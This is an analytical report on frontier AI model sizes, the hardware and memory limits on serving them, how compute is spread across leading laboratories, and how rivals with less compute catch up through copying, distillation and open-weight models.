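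In late 2024 OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second for each user and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo reached at most 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil calculated the trade-off between speed and cost for GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it, and found that a model needed to be about an eighth of GPT-4's size to match GPT-4o, or roughly 200 billion parameters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ran at about 60 tokens per second and cost $15. Anthropic might just have covered its costs at that price with a model as large as GPT-4 if its software was very efficient, but it presumably wanted a profit, so Erdil guessed that Sonnet had 400 billion parameters.

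The profit margin is the weakest part of the calculation, since a high price can mean a large model or a large profit. Outsiders also have to guess which chips the developer uses, how many requests it processes together and how many bits it stores per parameter. Erdil thought the figure for GPT-4o could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The shrinkage itself is more certain, because it also appeared in open-weight models. By the end of 2024, Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and Mistral Large 2 (123 billion) both beat the original GPT-4 on an index of many tests.

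Erdil attributed the change mainly to overtraining, distillation, the Chinchilla correction and longer reasoning. Developers could also spend extra compute generating better training text instead of training a larger model. But the Chinchilla correction could happen only once, demand was unlikely to jump again as it had after ChatGPT, and very small models have limits. Erdil therefore gave an 80 percent chance that most next-generation models, expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4.

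### Estimating size from what a model knows

A model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem, but its parameters have to store obscure facts, such as the year a small museum opened. Experiments suggest that a parameter can hold only about 2 to 4 bits of such knowledge. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) used this limit to estimate a model's size from the number of obscure facts it can recall.

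The test has 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, many of them about founding years or the work of little-known computer scientists. In the first version, Li gave it to 89 open-weight models of known size and fitted the line

score = 0.147 × log₁₀ N + 0.132

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Solving for N turns a closed model's score into a size. Because the scale is logarithmic, small differences in score matter a great deal. One extra percentage point raises the estimate by 17 percent, and ten points raise it almost fivefold. GPT-5.5 came out at 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 percent interval from 3.2 trillion to 29 trillion. The largest model behind the line had only 1.6 trillion, so this was a long extrapolation.

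The figure spread widely online. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, repeated the analysis with Li's code and found that at least 131 of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. For example, a quarter of the questions about researchers used a name that several researchers shared.

The other fault was in the scoring. Models lost a point for a wrong answer but not for a refusal, so small models, which guess a lot, should have had negative scores on the hardest levels. The code raised these scores to zero, contrary to a statement in the paper. This made the small models look better and flattened the fitted line, so the same lead in score corresponded to a much larger lead in size. Without the adjustment, a tenfold increase in parameters corresponded to a gain of about 28 points instead of 15.

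Correcting both faults lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with an interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC warned against treating this as the model's true size. The corrected line fitted the open models less well than the original, and neither version was reliable for models whose size is known. For Kimi K2.5, which has about 1 trillion parameters, the original method gave 3.1 trillion and the corrected one gave 680 billion.

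Li accepted the criticism and recalculated GPT-5.5's size with different scoring rules and sets of models. The results ranged from 1.9 trillion to 10.4 trillion parameters. In the revised paper, Li no longer penalises wrong answers, leaves out 89 ambiguous questions and uses 93 open models. Li now estimates GPT-5.5's size at 4.7 trillion, with an interval from 1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion.

For models of known size, the revised method is typically off by a factor of about 1.5, but 14 percent of its estimates are off by more than a factor of three. The calibration models include only two sizes of 1 trillion parameters or more, so the estimates for the largest closed models are less certain than their intervals suggest. The method also underestimates the size of models that often decline to answer. Without extended reasoning, its estimates are 1.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6, 538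 billion for Opus 4.7 and 236 billion for Opus 4.8. Li attributes this decline to more frequent refusals and treats such estimates as lower bounds.

Knowledge of obscure facts is still a better guide to a model's size than most test scores. At a fixed size, open-weight models gained about 2 percentage points a month on the GPQA science questions, so a newer model can match an older one many times its size. Their knowledge of obscure facts hardly improved over time, and Sturb and LawrenceC confirmed this in every check. In mixture-of-experts models, such knowledge also follows total parameters more closely than active ones, so the method mainly estimates the total.

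Researchers can also estimate a model's size from the probabilities that a developer's interface reveals. The last layer computes these from a list of numbers whose length is the model's width, so researchers can find the width by collecting the probabilities for many prompts and counting the independent patterns in them. They can then estimate the number of layers from the time the model takes to start answering. In a test on 32 open models, one such method's estimates of the width were off by an average of 23 percent. The number of parameters grows with the square of the width, so an error that large can change the estimated size by half.

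### Stated sizes and the return to growth

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has given the sizes of several Grok models, which makes them a useful check on these methods. In November 2025 Musk told investors that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 and Grok 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. In April 2026 Musk put the model then in use, Grok 4.20, at about 0.5 trillion, as the blogger alby13 (2026) recorded. None of the three was used to fit Li's line, and the revised estimates, in trillions of parameters, come fairly close:

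| Model | Stated size | Li's estimate | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 0.6–6.6 |
| Grok 4 | 3 | 2.0 | 0.6–6.3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2–2.2 |
| GPT-5 | – | 2.0 | 0.6–6.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 3.0 | 0.9–9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 1.6 | 0.5–5.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 3.5 | 1.1–11.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 4.7 | 1.5–15.1 |

The estimates for the Grok models are wrong by a factor of 1.5 at most. That is encouraging, but it covers only one developer, and Musk did not say how many parameters are active.

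Going by the stated sizes, xAI also shrank its models, by a factor of six between Grok 4 and Grok 4.20, and then made them larger again. Grok 4.5, which xAI was testing in June 2026, has 1.5 trillion parameters, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). In September, Musk put Grok 4.8 at 2.5 trillion parameters, as IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026) reported. The models in training in April included one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion.

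Musk has not said which of those two will become Grok 5. xAI had planned to release Grok 5 in early 2026 but had not done so by early December, according to 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). In its stock-market filing, xAI's parent company, SpaceX, commits only to "multiple trillions of parameters", according to *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026). Size also does not guarantee the best model. In November, Musk conceded that Grok 4.8 would not beat Claude Opus 5.5. Grok 4.8 had only just entered reinforcement learning, and EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) gives a rewrite of xAI's training software as one reason for the delay.

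Open-weight models, whose sizes are public, grew over the same period. DeepSeek's models went from 671 billion total parameters in V3 to 1.6 trillion in V4 Pro, and Moonshot's went from 1 trillion in Kimi K2 to 2.8 trillion in Kimi K3. Kimi K3 has more total parameters than GPT-4 reportedly has.

Erdil was therefore right that models would grow again, but it is hard to say whether the forecast for early 2025 came true. Grok 3 and the unreleased Llama 4 Behemoth exceeded 1.8 trillion parameters, and GPT-4.5 very probably did too, since OpenAI called it its largest model. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 were well below that size. GPT-5, released in August 2025, could be above or below it, because Li estimates 2.0 trillion parameters and Sturb and LawrenceC estimate 1.3 trillion. The evidence for growth beyond GPT-4 is much stronger for the models of 2026.

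### What prices can show

Prices can help most in comparing model sizes when they come from one developer at one time, because the chips and profit margins are then more likely to be similar. In 2026 Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens for Claude Mythos 5 and $5 for Opus 4.6. If its costs rise in proportion to active parameters and its margins were equal, Mythos 5 would have about twice as many active parameters. Li estimates 3.5 trillion total parameters for Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, and 1.6 trillion for Opus 4.6. That ratio is also about two, but the intervals overlap so much that Li's estimates alone would not show a difference.

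Price comparisons over time are much less reliable. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Opus 4 in May 2025 and $25 for Opus 4.6 less than a year later. Yet Li estimates that Opus 4.1, an updated version of Opus 4, has about 850 billion parameters, half as many as Opus 4.6. Newer chips, better software, competition or a smaller profit margin could each lower a price without any change in the model.

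Developers also sell the same parameters at different prices, as Anthropic does with the fast mode of Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI charges more for its Pro versions, but GPT-5.5 Pro scored less than 1 percentage point higher than GPT-5.5 on Li's test, so customers are probably paying for longer computation. When the earlier GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro were both wrong about an obscure fact, they gave the same wrong answer 56 percent of the time. Models from different companies almost never do, which suggests that GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro share the same parameters.

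### How memory limits size

When a mixture-of-experts model writes a token for a single user, the chips fetch only the active parameters from memory. But a busy service works on many requests at once, and their tokens go to different experts, so the chips read nearly all the parameters at every step. The whole model must therefore sit in fast memory, preferably within one group of chips joined by very fast links. An operator can spread the experts over several groups, as DeepSeek did with V3, but the chips then have to send data over slower connections in every layer.

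Until 2025, such a group was usually a server with eight Nvidia chips. Eight H100s have 0.64 terabytes of memory in total. Nvidia's GB200 rack links 72 larger units, which together have about 14 terabytes, or 22 times as much.

Outside analysts have used these figures to roughly estimate the largest model a laboratory could serve at a good speed. They assume that parameters take up half the memory and that intermediate results kept for each conversation take up the other half. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per parameter, a group with M terabytes of memory can then hold M trillion parameters.

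A laboratory can place a larger model on several groups, each holding some of its layers, but every token then has to pass through them in turn. If reading a chip's whole memory takes t milliseconds, a pass through k groups takes about k × t / 2 for the parameters and another t / 2 for the intermediate results:

time per pass = (k + 1) × t / 2

The analysts aim for 80 tokens per second. They assume the system uses a common technique of drafting several tokens and checking them together, which yields about three tokens per pass. Each pass can then take at most 37.5 milliseconds, so k can be at most 75 / t − 1, rounded down.

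| Linked group | Memory (terabytes) | Time to read it (milliseconds) | Groups in sequence | Largest model (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × H100 | 0.64 | 20 | 2 | 1.3 trillion |
| 8 × H200 | 1.1 | 30 | 1 | 1.1 trillion |
| GB200 rack | 14 | 24 | 2 | 28 trillion |
| GB300 rack | 20 | 36 | 1 | 20 trillion |
| Rubin rack | 20 | 13 | 4 | 80 trillion |

The H200 has more memory than the H100 but doesn't raise the limit, because reading all of that memory takes longer. The large increase comes with the GB200 rack. The newer Rubin chips raise the limit again, mainly by reading their memory faster.

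These are upper limits for one chosen speed. They leave out the time for arithmetic and for communication between chips, and storing parameters in 8 bits would halve the limits. A laboratory that accepts slower answers can serve a larger model. Erdil calculated that a company using 2024 hardware could have offered a model with 100 trillion parameters at 10 to 20 tokens per second for about $3,000 per million output tokens, but few customers would pay that much.

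### How sparsity raises total size

More memory makes a larger model possible, but the lab still has to pay for the computation. It can reduce that cost with a sparse model, which uses only a small share of its parameters for each token.

Samira Abnar and colleagues at Apple studied this trade-off in 2025 by training mixture-of-experts models with different shares of active parameters. For a fixed training budget, sparser models reached a lower loss, and the best design had more total parameters but fewer active ones. Their charts suggest that activating one parameter in eight helps about as much as tripling a dense model's training compute, and activating one in thirty about as much as increasing it sixfold. The best number of training tokens per active parameter rises by roughly the same factors.

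Meta's analysis for Llama 3 suggested about 40 tokens per parameter for a large dense model. With that starting point, the best designs for a budget of 10²⁶ FLOP are:

| Share of parameters active | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens | Serving one token (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 650 billion | 650 billion | 26 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| One in 8 | 370 billion | 3.0 trillion | 45 trillion | 0.75 trillion |
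| One in 30 | 260 billion | 7.9 trillion | 63 trillion | 0.53 trillion |

The sparsest model has twelve times as many parameters as the dense one but uses 59 percent less arithmetic per served token. Meta's figure of 40 was probably too high, so the differences between the rows are more reliable than the sizes.

Sparsity also has drawbacks. Sparse models take up more memory and need more training text. Abnar and colleagues found that they did worse on some tasks, such as reading comprehension, than denser models with the same loss. And when memory limits a model's total size, a lab with enough compute can get a better model by making more of the parameters active. High sparsity therefore suits developers with less compute. Kimi K3 is highly sparse, using about one parameter in 27.

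### What laboratories could train and serve

The same analysts combined the two calculations. They assumed that a leading laboratory uses one parameter in eight and trains on 120 tokens per active parameter. By the same steps as for the 20-to-1 rule, the best number of active parameters is then the square root of C / 720, where C is the training compute. Their guesses for the largest training runs give the following sizes:

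| Year of release | Assumed training compute (FLOP) | Best active size | Best total size | Largest model to serve at speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 170 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.3 trillion |
| 2024 | 2 × 10²⁶ | 530 billion | 4.2 trillion | 1.1–1.3 trillion |
| 2025 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 910 billion | 7.3 trillion | 28 trillion |
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 trillion | 11 trillion | 20–28 trillion |

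In 2024 the best size of model to train was more than three times the largest size that laboratories could serve at a good speed. If Erdil's estimate of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o is about right, demand and distillation pushed the size of released models below even that limit. From 2025 laboratories could serve models far larger than the best size to train, but only if they already had enough of the new racks.

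GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, before suitable hardware was widely available. If it had about 7 trillion parameters, the best size by this estimate, running it would have required five of the best eight-chip servers in sequence. At that size, it could have written at most about 44 tokens per second, even with the drafting technique. The hardware shortage may therefore have added to the high price that led OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4.5 from developers.

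The 2026 estimate of 11 trillion parameters is close to the size of the largest Grok model in training, but two to three times Li's figures for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The difference is within the error of both methods. The labs may also have chosen smaller models to keep serving costs down, and the assumed training budgets are guesses.

If the analysts' guess of 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP for 2027 is right, the formula gives about 23 trillion total parameters, which Rubin racks could serve. But it also gives 350 trillion training tokens, more than Epoch AI's central estimate of 300 trillion for the effective stock of public text. A lab would then have to repeat text more often, generate its own text, or put more of the compute into parameters.

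## Who has the compute, and what others can do with less (2023–2026)

Only a few developers have enough chips to train a model with trillions of parameters and also serve it to millions of people. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips from cloud companies, while Google and Meta use theirs for many purposes besides leading AI models. As a result, no public list shows how much computing capacity each lab has, and outsiders have to estimate it from electricity use and spending.

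### How outsiders count a laboratory's chips

OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it uses had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts power into H100-equivalents, which compare chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 uses about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. Nvidia's newer GB200 uses 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100s. One megawatt therefore supports about 690 H100-equivalents if the chips are H100s and 1,210 if they are GB200s.

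OpenAI mostly rents its chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year match the mix Nvidia had sold a few months earlier. The resulting estimate is 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. A separate estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025, is 1.64 million. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, where they give 384,000 and 506,000.

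Anthropic's figure is less certain. It rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. It may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for chips designed by Amazon and Google. One Amazon site in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, so a total above one million is plausible.

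### The leaders' share of the world's compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, gives estimates for five laboratories at the end of 2025. The last column compares them with the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running worldwide:

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents | 90 percent interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
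| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five laboratories had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 percent of a world total of 16 million. That total comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but data centres need time to install them, and the 16 million assumes a delay of three months. If the delay was six months, only 12 million were running, and the five laboratories' share was about half. Epoch AI thinks their share was probably smaller than that.

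Ownership of AI compute is much more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71 percent of the world's AI compute, by Epoch AI's count, but they rent much of it out. Google alone owns about a quarter, and roughly half of its capacity goes to its cloud business. Meta uses many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements.

OpenAI and Anthropic will probably take a larger share of the world's compute. OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. If two companies that together hold 20 percent quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples, they will hold about 40 percent after two and a half years and more than 80 percent after five. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute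 spending is increasing by 4x per year*. You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

By September 2026 Anthropic had signed agreements for at least 14.8 gigawatts of computing capacity, and OpenAI planned to have 30 gigawatts by 2030, as 龙玥 reported in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*. Dylan Patel, who founded SemiAnalysis, expects the two companies to control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. Signed capacity may arrive late or not at all, since data centres need sites, permits and grid connections. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the first thing to stop this growth.

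The leading labs can increase their compute faster than the rest of the world only until they use most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI calculates that after that point, quadrupling their compute every year would require worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres, already approaching $1 trillion a year, to more than double annually.

### Experiments, final runs and customers

A laboratory divides its chips between research and customers. Figures for three companies come from Epoch AI, which took Anthropic's from press reports and the other two from stock-market filings:

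| Company and period | Research and training | Serving customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai), first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, after giving research more in 2024. Anthropic seems to have shifted toward research instead. It spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026 and estimated that less than a third of that went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

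The final training run of a published model uses only part of a lab's research compute. Researchers use the rest to compare designs, fit scaling laws, test mixtures of text and train models that they never release. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research. Safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July 2026, and research carried out by AI about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

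This division limits what a laboratory can offer. As a rough calculation, suppose a laboratory has OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, gives half to research, and uses a quarter of that half for one training run. Over three months, at 40 percent of the chips' 16-bit peak speed, the run would use about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By the analysts' formula for sparse models that activate one parameter in eight, the best model for that budget would have about 970 billion active parameters and 7.8 trillion in total.

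The other half of the chips would serve this model. If they achieve 10 percent of their 8-bit peak speed, they can process about 8 trillion tokens a day, compared with 74 trillion for a model with 100 billion active parameters. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) implies that OpenAI's developer interface alone was handling about 20 trillion tokens a day at the end of March 2026. The 10 percent is a guess, and repeated text takes little compute to process, but the lab clearly couldn't give its best model to everyone. It would have to charge a high price, limit use, take chips from research or offer most people a smaller model.

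A laboratory with a tenth of the chips, divided the same way between training and serving, would train a model about a third as large, since the best model size grows with the square root of compute. The model would be weaker, and the laboratory could serve fewer users because it could generate only about a third as many tokens.

The limit on serving is loosening faster than you would expect from the number of chips. According to Jason Li in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

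### How much of a model's score comes from compute

If compute determined everything, a developer with a tenth of it could only wait for cheaper chips. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, and estimated each model's training compute as 6ND. Then they fitted

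log (y / (1 − y)) = b + 0.79 × log₁₀ C + period + developer + residual

Here y is the score after correcting for guessing, C is training compute and b is a constant. The period term measures progress that all developers share, and the developer term measures what one company does better than others. The residual is the part of a particular model's result that the other terms don't explain. Ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2, so a model with a score of 50 percent would reach 69 percent.

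Dividing any other term by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result gives the equivalent multiple of compute. The period term rose by 0.69 between the earliest and latest models, which is equivalent to 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5, times as much compute.

To explain progress at the top, the group compared the best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2 to 84.6 percent, an increase of 2.5 on the formula's scale. With rounding, the parts are:

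| Source of the change | Contribution |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Differences between the two companies | +0.3 |
| Other features of the two models | −1.3 |

More compute alone would have produced the whole improvement. By this method, compute accounts for 77 percent of Llama 2's performance and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's. Mertens and colleagues summarise this as 80 to 90 percent for frontier models.

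Technique matters far more for smaller models. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32 percent of the differences in score. Over the period, the compute needed to pass a score of 15 percent fell fiftyfold among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when small developers are included. Some companies were up to 61 times as efficient as the typical small developer. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

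### Weak points of the regression

The result for the frontier depends heavily on GPT-4.5, whose compute OpenAI has never published. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than six times the chip analysts' guess for the largest runs of 2025. With 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead, compute would account for 2.3 of the improvement under the same formula. They also repeated the analysis without any of these outside estimates, and scaling remained the main source of progress at the frontier.

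The slope is also uncertain. Among the 61 largest models from major developers, ten times the compute added only 0.47, compared with 1.10 among the 61 smaller ones. With a slope of 0.47, compute would account for 1.7 of the gain from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, and shared progress for 0.8. Compute would still matter most, but by a much smaller margin than in the headline result.

The estimates of "secret sauce" are least certain for the companies that people most want to compare. The central estimate for OpenAI is ten times the efficiency of a small developer, but the range within one standard error is 1.4 to 79 times. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had few models in the data, and nearly all were large, so the regression can hardly separate the effect of the companies' skill from the effect of their models' scale.

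Some of the efficiency of small models comes from larger ones. Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which passed 15 percent with the least compute of any model from the major developers, is a cut-down and distilled version of a larger model. The study's compute figure for Minitron, about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, would train a model of that size on only about 100 billion tokens, so it evidently leaves out the training of the larger model. In the regression, this saving appears as better technique.

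Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models because they had no data on how much compute those models use while answering. They also counted only training runs that led to released models. A company with more compute can run more experiments, and any resulting improvement appears in the developer term or the residual. The regression therefore can't show how well a developer with little compute would do with the same methods and ten times the chips.

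### Better methods on a smaller budget

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI examined whether developers with so much less compute could make up for it by inventing better methods. A shortage of chips gives them a reason to take risks on designs that save compute, and DeepSeek has produced influential ones. A leading lab may be more cautious, because a failed experiment in a very large training run costs more.

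However, inventing methods also takes compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which

progress = labour⁰·⁵⁵ × research compute⁰·⁴⁵

With equal research labour and a tenth of the compute, a laboratory would progress at about 35 percent of the leader's speed. It would need 6.6 times as much research labour to keep up. These estimates depend on assumed exponents for labour and compute, but a rival is unlikely to have several times as many good researchers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for prices. AI now does part of the research, which also favours laboratories with more chips.

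*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the compute used to develop 36 pretraining improvements in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the improvements that needed significant resources, the requirement doubled each year. But Barnett doubts that capping compute alone would hold back such work, so a small budget doesn't rule out good ideas. Epoch AI thinks laboratories with little compute will probably invent methods more slowly than the leaders. The transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI.

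### Copying ideas

Copying a method takes fewer resources than discovering it. After OpenAI showed that reasoning models worked, several other developers released their own within months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took a tenth as much compute as OpenAI's o1. In biology, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

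Knowing that something is possible removes much of the risk, and researchers who change employers bring knowledge with them. But a new training run may take three months, during which the leaders continue to improve. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more compute on experiments than on final runs, so they evidently still have to do their own research. The leaders also read their rivals' papers and study their open-weight models. Epoch AI doubts that copying favours labs with less compute enough to offset a tenfold gap.

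### Training on rivals' outputs

A company can also distil a competitor's model without permission by training on its answers. This takes little text. The models distilled from R1 needed only about 4 billion tokens, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. According to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), in September 2026 Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, and OpenAI accused users connected to Moonshot of trying to extract its models' hidden reasoning. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, 23 million exchanges would produce 23 billion tokens and cost about $575,000 at the price of Claude Opus 4.6, a small fraction of the cost of developing such a model.

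These accusations come from competitors with an interest in making them. Moonshot did not immediately respond to a request for comment from Reuters in November. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had slowed the company's work, and that it had turned to models from Google and Meta after OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs harder to copy. The source is anonymous, but the account is better evidence than the accusations alone because it comes from Moonshot's side.

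The safeguards also seem to have delayed Zhipu AI's GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that the company had planned to release in November. One of Reuters' sources partly blamed them for the delay. If that source is right, Zhipu AI was getting something from American models' answers that it couldn't quickly replace.

How much compute this saves is harder to measure. The open model Olmo 3, whose developers used distillation among other methods, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of their training tokens. Epoch AI treats this sixfold saving in tokens as an upper limit on the benefit of distillation for Olmo 3. Overall, it guesses that training on a leader's outputs can reduce the compute needed severalfold, but not tenfold. A developer still has to do its own reinforcement learning to get reliable reasoning across many kinds of task.

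This method can bring a rival close to the leading models, but only those it can use. A leading laboratory can make the method less effective by hiding its models' reasoning, closing suspicious accounts, or offering its strongest model only to selected customers.

### Will diminishing returns let cheap models catch up?

In 2025 Hans Gundlach and two colleagues at MIT, including Neil Thompson, argued that cheap models would catch up. As loss approaches the level that no model can go below, extra compute reduces it less and less. A leader can therefore raise its spending much faster than its rivals and still lose most of its advantage.

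The corrected Chinchilla constants illustrate the argument. Suppose the leader starts with ten times its rival's training compute and quadruples it every year, while the rival only doubles its own:

| Time | Leader's compute (FLOP) | Rival's compute (FLOP) | Ratio | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ | 10 | 0.032 |
| After 5 years | 10²⁹ | 3.2 × 10²⁶ | 320 | 0.033 |
| After 10 years | 10³² | 10²⁸ | 10,000 | 0.022 |

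The difference in loss hardly changes in the first five years and then shrinks, even though the leader ends up with 10,000 times as much compute as the other company. The later rows extrapolate far beyond the training runs used to fit the formula, and neither company could find enough text, but the difference would eventually shrink under any scaling law with a fixed lower limit on loss.

The argument is much weaker as a forecast of what the models can do, because a small difference in reliability can decide whether a long task succeeds. A model that fails at 1 percent of steps completes only 0.7 percent of tasks with 500 independent steps. Halving the failure rate raises this to 8 percent. If customers pay for longer and longer tasks, a shrinking difference in loss can be worth more money than before.

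Labs have also changed what they train for. The formula assumes one fixed goal, predicting ordinary text, but o1's advantage came from reinforcement learning, which had barely begun to give diminishing returns. A leader with the best models can also use them to speed up its own research. Gundlach and colleagues are probably right about any particular ability once the leaders have stopped finding new ways to improve it, but so far the leaders have kept moving to new abilities.

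### How far behind open-weight models are

Most developers of leading open-weight models have much less compute than OpenAI or Anthropic, so how long they take to match a closed model is a rough measure of these methods' combined effect. Cloutier and colleagues at SemiAnalysis divided recent history into three eras, each with its own set of tests, and measured how long open models took to match a closed model from the start of each era.

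The time taken to catch up roughly halved from each era to the next. In the first era, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, after about 17 months. In the second, DeepSeek took eight and a half months to match the preview of o1. In the third, which covers agents that write software and use tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

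A model that matches the first model of an era may still trail the current leader, which has usually improved by then. Cloutier and colleagues also found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their tests, but they preferred Fable for their own work. Developers can train models on tasks that closely resemble public tests, which probably makes open models look closer to the leading models than they are.

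Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months since January, slightly more than in October 2025. Four to six months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the lag in 2026, though neither source gives evidence that it is steadily disappearing.

The lag gives a rough estimate of the gap in compute. In Mertens and colleagues' data, shared progress made training about 7.5 times as efficient in some 20 months. If a developer's training compute also quadruples each year, its effective compute grows tenfold in ten or eleven months. A laboratory with a tenth of the leaders' compute and no other advantage should therefore be ten or eleven months behind. A lag of four to six months corresponds to a gap of 2.4 to 3.7 times. Open developers with a tenth of the compute would thus have made up a factor of about three or four,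 which agrees with Epoch AI's guess that distillation allows a several-fold reduction in compute. The estimate assumes that the rates from before 2025 still hold and that test scores are a fair measure.

### Mistral Large 4

The French company Mistral has published more than most labs about a training run on a moderate budget. It trained Mistral Large 4 from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk'*. The model has 1 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. Its predecessor, Mistral Large 3, has 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active, and Mistral trained it on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips.

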